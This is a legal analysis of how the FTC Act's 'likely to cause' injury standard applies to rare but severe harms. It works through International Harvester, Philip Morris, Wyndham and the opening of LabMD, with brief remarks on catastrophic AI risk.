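# Risk of future harm as injury under the FTC Act: LabMD, Wyndham and catastrophic AI risk

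## The unfairness test and the words "likely to cause"

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US government's main consumer protection agency. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and the FTC can order a company to stop an unfair practice even if the company has deceived nobody. Most FTC cases involve harm that has already happened, but a smaller and more contested group involves harm that may never happen.

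Suppose a storage company leaves its warehouse unlocked every night for a year. Nobody knows of anyone who went in, and nothing seems to be missing. The FTC finds out and wants to order the company to lock the door. Has the company injured its customers, or is it likely to? The real cases usually involve Social Security numbers or medical records on a computer network, but they raise the same legal question of how probable an injury must be before the FTC may act when no one can point to a victim. The question is harder for a harm that is improbable in any one year but could kill many people, which is how some people describe certain risks from advanced AI.

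### The three parts of Section 5(n)

The governing text is Section 5(n) of the Act (15 U.S.C. 45(n)), which comes from the U.S. Congress' *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1994* (1994). Congress wrote it as a limit on the agency. The FTC has no authority to call a practice unfair unless all of the following are true:

1. The practice "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers".
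2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

An injury is substantial if it is more than trivial or speculative, and a small harm to many people can qualify. In the warehouse example, the FTC can easily prove the second and third parts, because customers cannot check the door at night and a lock is cheap. The company will contest the first part, and if it wins on that, the case is over. LabMD, a medical testing laboratory that had left a file on some 9,300 patients open to users of a file-sharing network, won this way at trial. In *Opinion of the Commission*, the agency's 2016 ruling in that case, FTC chairwoman Edith Ramirez recounted that the trial judge dismissed the FTC's complaint on the first part alone and made no findings on whether LabMD's security was reasonable.

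Congress did not define "likely". A neighbouring clause of the U.S. Code (2018) is weak evidence of its meaning. The clause extends the FTC's authority to certain practices in foreign commerce that "are likely to cause reasonably foreseeable injury" in the United States. If "likely" meant only "foreseeable", one of the words would be redundant, so they probably differ in meaning. But the clause is about foreign commerce, and it does not specify how probable an injury must be to count as likely.

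### Where the words came from

For most of its history the FTC worked without a test of this kind. The original 1914 statute covered only "unfair methods of competition", and Congress added unfair acts or practices in 1938. In 1964, in a rule on cigarette advertising, the agency named three factors it considered: whether a practice injured consumers, whether it offended public policy, and whether it was unethical. During the 1970s the FTC began to rely on the public policy factor. In a speech the FTC (2003) published, an official called this a misuse of the agency's unfairness power and said it had caused consternation in Congress.

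In 1980 two senators, Wendell Ford and John Danforth, asked the FTC to explain the limits of its authority before a subcommittee held hearings on the subject. All five commissioners signed the reply, known as the Unfairness Statement. In it, the FTC (1980) made consumer injury the primary test, gave up the "unethical" factor as an independent ground, and kept public policy mainly as evidence of injury. It also set three conditions, none of which included the word "likely": the injury had to be substantial, benefits could not outweigh it, and consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

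In partly defining "substantial" injury, the commissioners wrote that the agency "is not concerned with trivial or merely speculative harms". Note 12 to that sentence adds that an injury may still be substantial if it does a small harm to many people, or if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". These two qualifications seem to correspond to the two exclusions, since a few dollars taken from each of a million people is not a trivial sum, and a serious chance of a definite harm is more than speculation. The note gives no figure for "significant".

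The FTC wrote in the letter that "unwarranted health and safety risks" may also support a finding of unfairness, without mentioning a completed injury. Its example was a settlement over free sample razor blades that small children could have picked up. This is the letter's broadest language about risk, but the commissioners showed some reluctance to use it. They cautioned that FTC action "might not be appropriate" where another agency has primary responsibility for a health or safety matter. They also noted that they had refused to write a disclosure rule on aerosol propellants because scientific and legislative bodies with better expertise or jurisdiction were already studying whether fluorocarbons were safe.

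The letter stated the agency's own policy and had no statutory force. Congress gave the test statutory force fourteen years later. The U.S. Senate's *Federal Trade Commission Act Amendments of 1993* (1993), which Danforth co-sponsored, already contained the phrase "causes or is likely to cause" when it came out of committee in August 1993, and the Senate passed the same words that September. The final Act of August 1994 kept them and added two sentences to the provision, which allow the FTC to weigh established public policy as evidence but not to make it a primary basis for its decision.

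According to Report 103-130, as Ramirez quotes it, the Senate committee "intended to codify" the principles of the Unfairness Statement and wanted the FTC to develop the law "with a firm grounding in the precedents decided under this authority". None of the passages she quotes explains why the drafters chose "likely".

D. Michael Chappell, the administrative law judge (ALJ) who tried the LabMD case inside the agency, concluded from this history that Congress had implicitly "considered, but rejected" the risk language of note 12. Ramirez, reversing him for the Commission, found no sign of a rejection and concluded that Congress had specifically approved the Statement's discussion of substantial injury, including note 12.

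Chappell had a point, since Congress knew the Statement and wrote a different word. But saying that Congress "rejected" the phrase "significant risk" overstates the record, because neither Senate text contains the phrase and so the senators never struck it out. Section 5(n) also omits the other half of note 12, on small harms to many people, and that half is still good law. Ramirez's inference is incomplete too. She could cite the Senate report directly for the small-harm half, but for the risk half she relied on the committee's general approval of the Statement. A legislature can approve of a policy letter and still enact a narrower word than the letter used. The history does not settle how probable a "likely" injury must be.

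### Two ways for a risk to count

There are two arguments the FTC could make about the unlocked warehouse, and they rest on different words of the statute.

The FTC could argue that the risk is itself a present injury. The unlocked door already leaves the customers worse off, even if no thief ever comes, because anyone who tries the handle can take their goods. On this argument, the company already "causes" substantial injury. The FTC would have to show that the risk is significant and that the threatened harm is concrete, but not that a theft is likely.

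The FTC could instead argue that the theft is the injury. No theft has happened, so the FTC has to say that the open door is "likely to cause" one, and its case then depends on how probable a theft must be to count as "likely".

Note 12 does not separate these arguments. In the commissioners' wording, an *injury* raises a significant risk, so risk bears on whether the injury is substantial, not on causation. The 1980 test had no other element under which risk could count. After Congress wrote "likely to cause" into the statute, risk could count under either substantiality or causation.

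The FTC's staff lawyers in the LabMD case, known as Complaint Counsel, used the first argument. Sheer, VanDruff and colleagues (2016), in *Complaint Counsel's Corrected Appeal Brief*, told the commissioners that a practice causing a significant risk of concrete harm causes substantial injury. They reasoned that Congress had codified the Unfairness Statement, including the standard in note 12. They also cited two appeals court decisions, *American Financial Services* (1985) and *Neovi* (2010). *American Financial Services* predates Section 5(n), so it cannot show what "likely to cause" means there.

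TechFreedom, a technology policy group that filed a brief on LabMD's side, objected that this left the words "likely to cause" with no meaning. If creating a significant risk already counts as causing injury, the FTC would never need to prove that an injury was likely, and courts are reluctant to read a statute in a way that makes some of its words redundant. One possible answer is that the words could still cover a practice that has not yet exposed anyone to danger but soon will, such as a defective product a week before it goes on sale. But that would leave the phrase covering little, even though Congress put it in the first line of the test.

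Ramirez avoided the difficulty in a footnote, where she wrote that the practices in LabMD that created a significant risk were "more properly analyzed" as likely to cause injury. She left open the argument that a risk can be a present injury, and it came back in *FTC v. Kochava*, a case about the sale of location data that others could misuse. She also kept the staff's threshold of significant risk, but treated meeting it as enough to make an injury "likely". This gives the statutory words some effect, but it reads into "likely" a standard that the commissioners had first written to explain "substantial". LabMD had argued in its brief that "no basis in law exists" for treating the two as equivalent. Chappell had read "likely" to require a high probability, and the choice between his reading and Ramirez's was the main legal dispute when the case came before the commissioners.

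People tend to confuse the likelihood of harm with the standard for proving facts. TechFreedom's president, Berin Szoka, said that the staff must prove actual harm or likelihood of harm "by a preponderance of the evidence", which means that the facts are more probably true than not. The FTC could meet that standard by proving that the open door creates a one-in-fifty chance of theft each year. Whether that chance makes the theft "likely" is a question about what the statute means, which evidence about the door can't answer.

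### How a case travels

The FTC can bring an unfairness case inside the agency or in a federal court.

The commissioners vote to issue a complaint, Complaint Counsel prosecute it, and an ALJ, the agency's in-house trial judge, hears the evidence and writes an initial decision. The losing side can appeal to the commissioners, who decide the law and the facts afresh. If they find a violation, they issue a cease-and-desist order. The commissioners issued the LabMD complaint in August 2013, Chappell ruled in November 2015, and the commissioners reversed him in 2016. LabMD tried unsuccessfully to get federal courts to halt the case. In 2015 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, held that courts could review the company's arguments only after the agency had finished.

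The company can ask a court of appeals to review the order. Under the 1994 amendments, the order takes effect sixty days after the company receives it, unless the Commission or a court grants a stay, which suspends the order during the appeal. A court that grants a stay gives only a provisional view of the merits and may later decide differently. The courts have the final say on what "unfair" means, as the FTC acknowledged in the 1980 letter.

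The FTC can also sue for an injunction in federal district court under Section 13(b) of the Act without going before its own judge, as it did against the hotel company Wyndham, the router maker D-Link and the data broker Kochava.

Many companies accept a consent order instead of litigating. A consent order is a settlement that no court has tested and that binds only its parties. The FTC announced its fiftieth data security settlement in January 2014, before any appeals court had ruled on how Section 5(n) applies to data security. The FTC can seek civil penalties from a company that knowingly engages in a practice the agency has condemned in an order against someone else, but Congress excluded consent orders from that power in 1994.

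Several of the rulings on "likely to cause" were decisions on motions to dismiss. A company files such a motion at the start of a case to argue that the complaint fails even if the facts it alleges are true. The judge assumes they are true, hears no witnesses, and decides whether they would plausibly amount to a violation. If the judge denies the motion, the FTC can try to prove its case, but the judge has not found that an injury was likely. If the judge grants it, the FTC has alleged too little, but it can often amend the complaint.

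The FTC's commissioners denied LabMD's first motion to dismiss in January 2014, writing that a practice meets the injury test if it "raises a significant risk of concrete harm". Sheer and colleagues argued that this statement was controlling and that Chappell had made a clear legal error by disregarding it. LabMD replied that the FTC could not treat the decision as controlling because it was made before anyone had heard evidence on the merits.

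## International Harvester and Philip Morris: rare but severe injuries

The FTC relies on two cases to argue that an improbable injury can still be "likely". Both are older than Section 5(n), and neither involves data. International Harvester concerned tractors that sprayed hot gasoline on farmers, and Philip Morris concerned the free razor blades that the FTC had used as an example in its 1980 letter. Ramirez cited both in 2016 to support the claim that a practice may be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if its likelihood is low. International Harvester carries more weight because the FTC tried and decided it, while Philip Morris was settled.

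### How the tractors burned people

The facts are in the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), which contains the ALJ's findings, the commissioners' opinion and a partial dissent. Between 1939 and 1978 International Harvester built 1,363,063 gasoline tractors of the models at issue, all with the fuel tank between the engine and the driver. Engine heat could raise the fuel to as much as 65°F above the air temperature. Gasoline starts to boil at about 95°F, so the fuel could start to boil in ordinary use.

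If vapor formed faster than the vent in the fuel cap could release it, pressure built up in the tank. The pressure held back further boiling while the fuel kept getting hotter. If the cap then came off, much of that heat went into boiling the fuel all at once, and gasoline shot out of the filler neck. The parties called this "fuel geysering". In one company test, the gasoline rose twenty feet and the tank lost seven gallons. The exhaust manifold could reach 1,200°F, hot enough to ignite gasoline without a spark.

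A driver could prevent it by keeping the cap tight until the engine had cooled. But some older models had no fuel gauge, so farmers opened the cap to check the fuel level. Excess pressure could also make the engine sputter or stall, as an empty tank does, which gave the driver a reason to open the cap while the pressure was high.

The record contained more than 90 incidents between the mid-1950s and August 1981. Witnesses at trial identified twelve that caused serious burns, and one of the twelve victims died. Harvester acknowledged two more deaths in fires that may have had other causes. The true totals were probably higher, because the company had lost or discarded some early files and owners did not report every accident.

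By 1955 Harvester had heard that gasoline was spraying owners when they removed the cap, and in 1957 it received its first report of a burned driver. In 1958 it sent a bulletin to its dealers, who generally did not pass such bulletins on. In 1963, when injured farmers were already suing, it added a warning to the manuals for new tractors, but the warning did not mention geysering and owners of older tractors never got it. A 1976 decal reached few people because the company made only 980 gasoline tractors after 1975. In August 1980 Harvester wrote to some 630,000 customers, described the hazard plainly and offered a free cap that would prevent it. The FTC issued its complaint two months later.

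### Unfair but not deceptive

The FTC alleged that Harvester's failure to warn was both deceptive and unfair, but not that the tractors were defective. The two charges had different outcomes.

On deception, the question was whether selling the tractor without a warning falsely implied that it was reasonably safe. The commissioners held that it was reasonably safe. In this part of the opinion, they cited the accident rate, "less than .001 percent", as a reason to reject the charge, since a machine that so rarely hurts anyone is fit for normal use.

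The commissioners assessed unfairness using the three conditions of the 1980 Unfairness Statement. They began with injury, which they quickly found: "There clearly has been serious consumer injury." One person had died and eleven others had burns, many of them disfiguring. Harvester had spent about $2.8 million on the 1980 letters and accompanying advertisements, and the commissioners had no doubt that the injuries a warning could have prevented outweighed that cost. They added that a clear sentence in the operating manual might have been enough.

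Harvester's best argument was that farmers could have avoided the injury by leaving the cap alone, as the manuals told them to. The commissioners answered that people can't reasonably avoid a danger if they don't know why the precaution matters. Farmers knew opening a hot tank was bad practice, but they thought it was dangerous only near a flame. One farmer testified, "Not in my wildest imagination had I thought that could happen."

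The commissioners issued no order because the 1980 campaign had already achieved what an order could and the industry had moved to diesel. They also refused Complaint Counsel's request for an order covering every safety hazard on Harvester's farm equipment, partly because they could not define "safety hazard" without listing all possible causes of accidents. Without a cease-and-desist order, Harvester had nothing to challenge in a court of appeals, so the reasoning has the Commission's authority but not a court's.

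### Where ".001 percent" comes from

The commissioners divided the twelve known injuries by roughly 1.3 million tractors:

12 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ 0.0000092, or about 0.0009 percent

That is one serious injury for every 108,000 tractors over more than forty years. Counting all 90 incidents, including those in which nobody was badly hurt, gives a rate of about 0.007 percent, or one tractor in 15,000.

Even these numbers depend on which incidents were reported. At least 24 of the incidents occurred in 1980 and 1981, compared with at least 30 in the 1970s. The 1980 letter may have prompted more owners to come forward, or older tractors and more volatile gasoline may have made geysering more common. The apparent danger also depends on the choice of denominator. Harvester contended that there had been one incident for every 500 million hours of tractor operation, which makes the danger seem negligible.

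Commissioner Patricia Bailey agreed that Harvester's silence was unfair, though she thought it was also deceptive. But she objected to the use of the accident rate. She thought the FTC should have asked whether the conditions for an accident could reasonably be expected to occur. Heat and pressure built up in all the tractors, and drivers predictably opened the cap, so the danger was there each time a farmer used the machine. In her hypothetical, Harvester kept quiet until 130 farmers were dead or disfigured, and the accident rate was still only .01 percent.

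The majority replied that everyone is "at risk" of everything at every moment, and that a concept of risk with no measure of probability cannot produce a usable rule. Accident rates were the best measure available because there were forty years of experience with hundreds of thousands of tractors. Where there was no experience, the FTC would use "the most probative indirect evidence" it could find.

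The majority was right that a hazard has to have a probability. The ALJ found a "reasonable likelihood" that a cap would come off a hot or running tractor, but a cap coming off is only one step towards a burn and happens much more often than burns do. Bailey's example is still useful because it shows how a percentage per tractor can obscure how many people are hospitalized.

### Expected harm

To compare a rare injury with the cost of preventing it, one needs its expected harm:

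expected harm = probability of the injury × magnitude of the injury

A precaution is worth requiring if it reduces expected harm by more than it costs. In unfairness law, this comparison falls mainly under the third part of Section 5(n), where the money a company saves by skipping the precaution counts as a benefit to be weighed against the injury.

The commissioners in *Harvester* said that they would not put an exact dollar value on an injury or a life, would give consumers the benefit of the doubt in close cases, and would not impose costs of millions of dollars "to prevent a bruised elbow". They did not write an equation, but in 2015 a federal appeals court came closer to the formula. Ramirez quoted its description of the unfairness test as "a cost-benefit analysis" that considers "the probability and expected size" of harms along with the cost of better protection.

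The *Harvester* record supplies a probability and a cost but no magnitude. Assume, then, that each serious burn or death counts as a loss of $1 million on average. Assume also that a campaign like the one in 1980, run early enough and at the same cost, would have prevented all twelve. The figures per tractor are:

- Expected harm: 0.0000092 × $1,000,000 ≈ $9.20
- Cost of the warning: $2,800,000 ÷ 1,300,000 ≈ $2.15

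On these assumptions, the warning was worth about four times what it cost. It would still have been worth more than it cost if the average injury were valued at anything above about $233,000, or if it had prevented only three of the twelve injuries, valued at $1 million each.

### A low rate per tractor and a low chance that anyone is hurt

The rate of .001 percent is the chance that a given tractor will burn someone. The chance that Harvester's silence would lead to at least one person being burned is very high. With 1.3 million tractors, a rate of one in 108,000 means about twelve serious injuries. If the accidents are independent, the chance of no injuries is about six in a million.

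Whether an injury was "likely" could depend on whether the FTC considered one tractor, all the tractors for a year, or all the tractors for as long as farmers used them. If the twelve injuries had been spread evenly over forty years, the chance of at least one in any given year would have been about one in four.

Expected harm does not capture this difference. If a single event with the same probability of one in 108,000 would injure all 1.3 million owners at once, the expected number of injuries would still be twelve, but the chance that anyone is hurt would be less than .001 percent. *Harvester* was about separate injuries to individual owners, so it is a poor guide to a hazard that would injure everyone at once.

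### What the FTC can take from *Harvester*

Ramirez described *Harvester* as a case in which "the likelihood of harm was low but the injuries were severe". That is accurate for a single farmer, but on the page she cited, the commissioners found that serious injury had clearly occurred. They did not have to decide whether an injury was likely, because twelve had already happened. The low injury rate comes from the discussion of deception a page earlier, where it helped International Harvester.

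In International Harvester, the commissioners held that a practice that severely harms a small number of people meets the substantial injury requirement, citing note 12 of the Unfairness Statement, which refers to "a significant risk of concrete harm". So in 1984 a hazard that hurt one tractor owner in 108,000 could satisfy note 12, which gives some support to the FTC's view that a "significant" risk need not be a frequent one. But the burns had already happened when the commissioners used the note to explain why a few severe ones were enough, and they did not decide how probable a first burn would have to be.

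*Harvester* also doesn't help to choose between Chappell's reading of "likely" and Ramirez's. Section 5(n) refers to injury to "consumers", in the plural. If it is enough that some consumer will probably be hurt, Harvester's silence was likely to cause injury even under Chappell's standard of high probability. If the FTC instead had to show that injury was likely for each consumer, the risk from the tractors would fall far short of that standard, as would the risk from most dangerous products. The second reading seems implausible, but the commissioners had no reason to rule it out.

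A footnote in *Harvester* supports the FTC better. The commissioners wrote that unfairness cases usually involve "actual and completed harms" but, citing the Unfairness Statement's phrase "unwarranted health and safety risks", added that such cases "may also be brought on the basis of likely rather than actual injury". Ten years before Congress put "likely" into the statute, the FTC was already using the word to explain "risks". This is evidence for Ramirez's view that the two ideas were always close in meaning. But the footnote is dictum, since the injuries in *Harvester* were actual, and the commissioners did not specify in it how large a risk has to be.

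An objection to using *Harvester* at all is that the commissioners decided it under the 1980 conditions, before the words "likely to cause" were part of the test. The FTC answers that the Senate committee, in a passage Ramirez quoted, wanted the agency to keep building on its earlier unfairness precedents. *Harvester* was one of the most prominent of these, and the FTC had printed the Unfairness Statement as an appendix to it. This answer is partly right. *Harvester* survived the 1994 amendments, and the FTC may rely on what the commissioners decided there about substantial injury, costs and avoidability. But they never ruled on the meaning of "likely to cause", so Congress had no such ruling to preserve.

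### The razor blades

*Philip Morris* (1973) looks like the case the FTC needs, because nobody was hurt. Philip Morris distributed free sample razor blades to people who had not asked for them, in a way that could put the blades in the hands of small children. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote in *FTC Action Has Razor Workers on Edge* that the company had owned the American Safety Razor Company since 1960, which is presumably why a tobacco company was giving away blades. The FTC treated the giveaway as unfair, and Ramirez stressed that it did so "even though no child had yet been injured".

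She also wrote that the Commission "found" the practice unfair, which is too strong, because Philip Morris settled and nobody argued about whether an injury was probable enough. Commissioners marked *Philip Morris* as a consent case when they cited it in 1980 and 1984. Bailey raised a further doubt in her *Harvester* opinion, noting that cases cited for the FTC's power to stop health and safety risks as unfair, including *Philip Morris*, generally involved a finding of deception too.

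The probability of injury is also unknown. When the commissioners cited the case, they gave neither the number of blades nor an estimate of how often a child would find one. If the company sent out enough blades, it may have been nearly certain that some child would eventually be cut, just as it was nearly certain that some farmer would be burned. The absence of an injury when the FTC stepped in does not show that one was unlikely, since the agency may have acted quickly.

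*Philip Morris* still has some historical value. It appeared in the 1980 letter, so it is fair to infer that Congress knew the FTC claimed the power to act before the first injury. But the words "is likely to cause" now give the FTC that power expressly, so the agency no longer needs a settlement as proof. The remaining dispute is over how probable the injury must be, which *Philip Morris* does not resolve.

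Other cases the commissioners mentioned in *Harvester* have the same limits. The FTC litigated *Stupell Enterprises* (1965), in which a toy had caused three eye injuries, but it charged deception. In *Uncle Ben's* (1977), the FTC objected to a television advertisement that showed a child cooking without an adult, because children might copy it. As with the razor blades, the danger lay in the future, and the case also ended in a consent order.

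## FTC v. Wyndham: three completed breaches and a remark on likely injury

In August 2015, in the FTC's case against the hotel company Wyndham, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on whether weak data security can be an unfair practice. Judge Thomas Ambro, who wrote the opinion, remarked that the FTC may act on an injury that is likely but has not happened. The FTC could now cite a court on this point as well as its own footnote in *Harvester*. But hackers had already stolen from Wyndham's guests three times, so the court did not have to decide how probable an injury must be.

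### The three intrusions

Ambro (2015), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, took the facts from the FTC's complaint, and nobody tested them at trial. Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details on a computer system that Wyndham specified, and a network run from Phoenix, Arizona, connected these systems. A weakness at one hotel could therefore expose guests at the others.

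According to the FTC, Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", after the company that developed the software. Wyndham had no firewalls between the hotels, its own network and the internet. It knowingly connected a hotel to its network whose operating system had not received a security update in over three years. It also lacked an adequate list of the computers on the network, so it could not find the source of at least one attack.

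In April 2008 hackers broke into a Phoenix hotel's network and guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator account at Wyndham. They took data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. Hackers got in again in March 2009 and took card data on about 50,000 people. Wyndham noticed only after two months, when guests complained about fraudulent charges, and then found the malware from the first attack on the systems of more than thirty hotels. A third intrusion, in late 2009, exposed about 69,000 more people, and Wyndham learned of it from a credit card company.

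The FTC alleged that hackers took the card data of more than 619,000 consumers in total, and that the fraud came to at least $10.6 million. That averages about $17 per consumer, which is a clear example of a small harm to many people if the consumers bore the loss.

### The trial judge and the missing question

When Wyndham moved to dismiss the case, it argued that card theft never substantially injures consumers, because federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized charges at $50 and the card companies waive even that. Salas (2014), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation*, rejected the argument at this stage because the FTC had alleged that some charges were never reimbursed. It also seemed to her that whether consumers could have avoided the loss by asking their banks to cancel the charges depended on the facts.

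Wyndham's other argument, which bore more directly on future harm, relied on *Reilly v. Ceridian* (2011). In that case, the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal of a private suit against a hacked payroll company because the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had misused their data, and it called the feared misuse "only speculative". Salas answered that the FTC did allege misuse. If the hackers had copied the card numbers and never used them, she would have had to decide whether the reasoning in *Reilly* also limits the FTC, whose statute covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury. The complaint did allege that the exposure of the data "has caused and is likely to cause" injury, but the fraud that had already happened was enough for her. She added that her decision was not "a blank check to sustain a lawsuit against every business that has been hacked".

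Salas let Wyndham appeal before trial, and the Third Circuit agreed to hear two questions:

1. Does the FTC's authority over unfair practices extend to data security?
2. If so, did Wyndham have fair notice that its own security could fall short?

The court answered yes to both. Wyndham also wanted it to rule that the FTC had not properly alleged an unfair practice, but Ambro declined in a footnote because that question was not part of the appeal. Some commentators missed this. *Third Circuit Upholds FTC's Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reported that the court held the allegations of substantial injury sufficient, but only Salas had held that.

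Wyndham argued that Congress would not have needed to pass three later statutes giving the FTC specific powers over personal data if the FTC already had general authority. Ambro replied that each statute added something. One of them, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, required the FTC to set standards for financial companies against unauthorized access that "could result in substantial harm or inconvenience" to a customer. Ambro read this wording as relieving the FTC of some of the burdens of Section 5(n). His reading suggests, though he did not say so, that "likely to cause" requires more than a possibility of harm.

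### The passage on likely injury

Ambro made the remark about future harm while answering a different argument. Wyndham contended that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimized the business itself. Ambro said he could think of no authority for this principle and gave three reasons against it.

Ambro began by writing that unfairness claims "usually involve actual and completed harms" but may also rest on likely injury. He quoted both halves of this sentence from *Harvester*, where the second was already dictum. He cited no case in which a court had found a practice unfair before it hurt anyone.

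Ambro then wrote that the Act "expressly contemplates the possibility that conduct can be unfair before actual injury occurs", and quoted Section 5(n) with emphasis added. This is a stronger reason because it rests on the statute. It allows the FTC to act before injury occurs, but Ambro did not write that a possible injury is enough. The words he quoted still require a likely injury, and his sentence doesn't settle how probable it must be.

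Ambro's last reason, which he introduced with "More importantly", was that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even if someone else was the more immediate cause. This is the reason that answers Wyndham's objection, which was about who caused the harm, not when it occurred.

The first two sentences are therefore dictum. Wyndham would have lost without them, because the FTC had alleged $10.6 million in completed fraud. Ambro also relied on completed harm in his reply to another of Wyndham's arguments. Wyndham warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets that are "sloppy about sweeping up banana peels". Ambro answered that a supermarket that left so many peels around that 619,000 customers fell should hardly be immune. That is a good answer in Wyndham's case, but it doesn't address whether a supermarket would be liable before anyone had slipped.

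Lawyers described the passage differently at the time. The law firm Cooley, in *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority*, called it dicta and warned that the FTC might still use it against companies whose customers had suffered no actual harm. The blog TeachPrivacy described the same passage as something the court "held". Cooley was right that it was dicta, but this matters less than it might seem, because any later court can read "is likely to cause" for itself and conclude that the FTC need not wait for a victim. The harder question is what "likely" means, and the passage gives no guidance on it.

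### When someone else does the harm

The point about foreseeable harm is more firmly part of the decision. Ambro took it from the law of negligence, as summarized in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under that rule, if a company's conduct is negligent because a third person might do something, the third person's doing it doesn't free the company from liability, even if the act is a crime. In the warehouse example, the reason to lock the door is that a thief might come in, so the owner can't avoid responsibility by blaming the thief.

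Wyndham did not claim that the intrusions were unforeseeable. Ambro thought such a claim would have been particularly implausible for the second and third, since hackers had already broken in by then.

The FTC still has to connect the company's failures to what the third party did. Salas found that the FTC had alleged enough of a connection by matching particular failures to steps in the attacks. Wyndham allowed easily guessed passwords, and the hackers got in by guessing. It had no firewalls between the hotels, and the hackers moved from one hotel's system to others. It also lacked an adequate inventory of its computers and took almost four months to determine that hackers had compromised its network. The same reasoning could matter to a company whose AI model other people misuse.

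Foreseeability does not replace the requirement that an injury be likely. A fire in a particular house is foreseeable, which is why people buy insurance, but it is unlikely in any given year. The rule in *Wyndham* determines whether a company is responsible for what a hacker does, not whether injury from a hack is likely.

### "Probability and expected size"

Later, in his discussion of fair notice, Ambro wrote that the unfairness test in Section 5(n) calls for "a cost-benefit analysis" of several factors. These include the "probability and expected size" of harms that consumers can't reasonably avoid "given a certain level of cybersecurity", and the costs to consumers if the company invests in stronger security.

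The words about a "certain level" of security make the test a comparison between two levels. No hotel can reduce the risk of a breach to zero, so the test measures how much expected harm a further precaution would remove.

Wyndham's three intrusions allegedly led to an average of about $3.5 million in fraud each. If firewalls and better passwords had cut the chance of such an intrusion from 50 percent a year to 10 percent, they would have prevented an expected $1.4 million of fraud a year. They would have been worth buying if they cost less than that per year.

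This calculation has no minimum probability. A precaution that removes a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a $1.4 trillion loss also prevents an expected loss of $1.4 million a year. The description is therefore useful to anyone who favors a sliding scale, and the FTC quoted it in *LabMD* the following year. It also carries more weight than the remark on likely injury, because Ambro used it to explain why the statute gives companies a standard they can follow.

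But Ambro needed only to show that a standard existed, not how it applies to remote risks. Although his summary covers all three parts of Section 5(n) at once, under the statute a practice must cause injury or be likely to cause it before that injury is weighed against the benefits. He did not say that a severe enough harm can make up for a low probability at that first step, and no one had asked him to decide that. He also left open whether Wyndham's security failed the cost-benefit test and whether a practice that meets all three parts of Section 5(n) is always unfair.

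### Fair notice

The Constitution's guarantee of due process prevents the government from punishing someone under a law that gives no fair warning of what it prohibits. Wyndham argued that the FTC had never told companies which security measures they had to take. The company said it was entitled to know the FTC's interpretation of the law with "ascertainable certainty".

Ambro explained that courts use this strict standard when they defer to an agency's reading of the law. An agency may choose any reasonable reading, even if it is not the best, and may change it when a new president takes office, so companies need clear warning. A court looks for the best reading by familiar methods, which a company's lawyers can use too. Wyndham had insisted seven times that no FTC interpretation deserved deference in its case. Ambro concluded that the court was therefore interpreting the statute itself,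 and that Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant. In 2024, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the Supreme Court's practice of deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so the strict standard is probably harder to invoke in an unfairness case now.

Under the lenient standard that remains, a civil law that regulates business fails only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all". Courts require less precision than in criminal law because the consequences are smaller. They also assume that businesses plan ahead and can look up the law before they act. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court could find its conduct unlawful, even if there will be close cases.

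Wyndham's was not one of them. The FTC accused it of having no firewalls at critical points, not just weak ones. Ambro thought it should have been "painfully clear" to the company, at least after the second attack, that a court could rule against it. The FTC had also published a security guide in 2007 that advised against many of the same practices, and it had filed complaints against other companies. Every allegation in its complaint against the payment processor CardSystems closely resembled one against Wyndham. But Ambro agreed with Wyndham that the orders settling such complaints were "of little use" for working out what the law required, because the companies admitted nothing and the orders concerned their future conduct.

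A company that has never had a breach could not be faulted, as Wyndham could, for ignoring two earlier ones. If its product is new, there may also be no guide or comparable complaint. The company would have a better argument than Wyndham had, but Ambro's standard would still require it to consider the probability and size of the harms it could foresee.

### The settlement

The FTC and Wyndham settled before trial. They filed the settlement on December 9, 2015, and the court entered it two days later, according to *Wyndham and FTC Agree to Consent Order Ending Data Security Breach Litigation* (2015), by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that had represented Wyndham. Wyndham admitted no violation and paid nothing under the order.

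The *Stipulated Order for Injunction* (2015), entered by the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, requires Wyndham's hotel subsidiary to run a security program for payment card data for twenty years. Each year an independent assessor checks the company against the card industry's security standard and certifies how it protects its connections to the franchise hotels. The company must also consider the risks these connections create, which the FTC regarded as essential because the breaches it alleged had arisen from weaknesses in the connections. If the assessor certifies full compliance, the company also counts as complying with the security program requirement, unless it has misled the assessor or made a significant change without a new certification. After any breach involving more than 10,000 card numbers, the company has 180 days to obtain a forensic report and ten more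 days to send it to the FTC.

The order also requires Wyndham to identify material risks that "could result in" the theft or misuse of card data and to control them with reasonable safeguards. A risk can meet this standard without being likely, but Wyndham agreed to the standard, so no court had to decide whether Section 5(n) supports it.

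## LabMD before the FTC: possibility, probability and significant risk

When the FTC sued Wyndham, hackers had already stolen from its guests. In the LabMD case, the agency never identified a patient whose data anyone had misused, so the case depended much more on what "likely to cause" means. The blogger Dissent (2015), in *FTC v. LabMD*, called it the first data security case the FTC had brought without a report of concrete injury. Chappell, who tried the case, and the commissioners, who reversed him, interpreted "likely to cause" differently.

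### The file in the shared folder

LabMD tested blood and tissue samples for doctors from 2001 until January 2014. It often copied the records of all of a doctor's patients, and it never deleted any. According to Sheer and colleagues, it held the names, Social Security numbers and medical details of more than 750,000 people, including 100,000 for whom it had never run a test.

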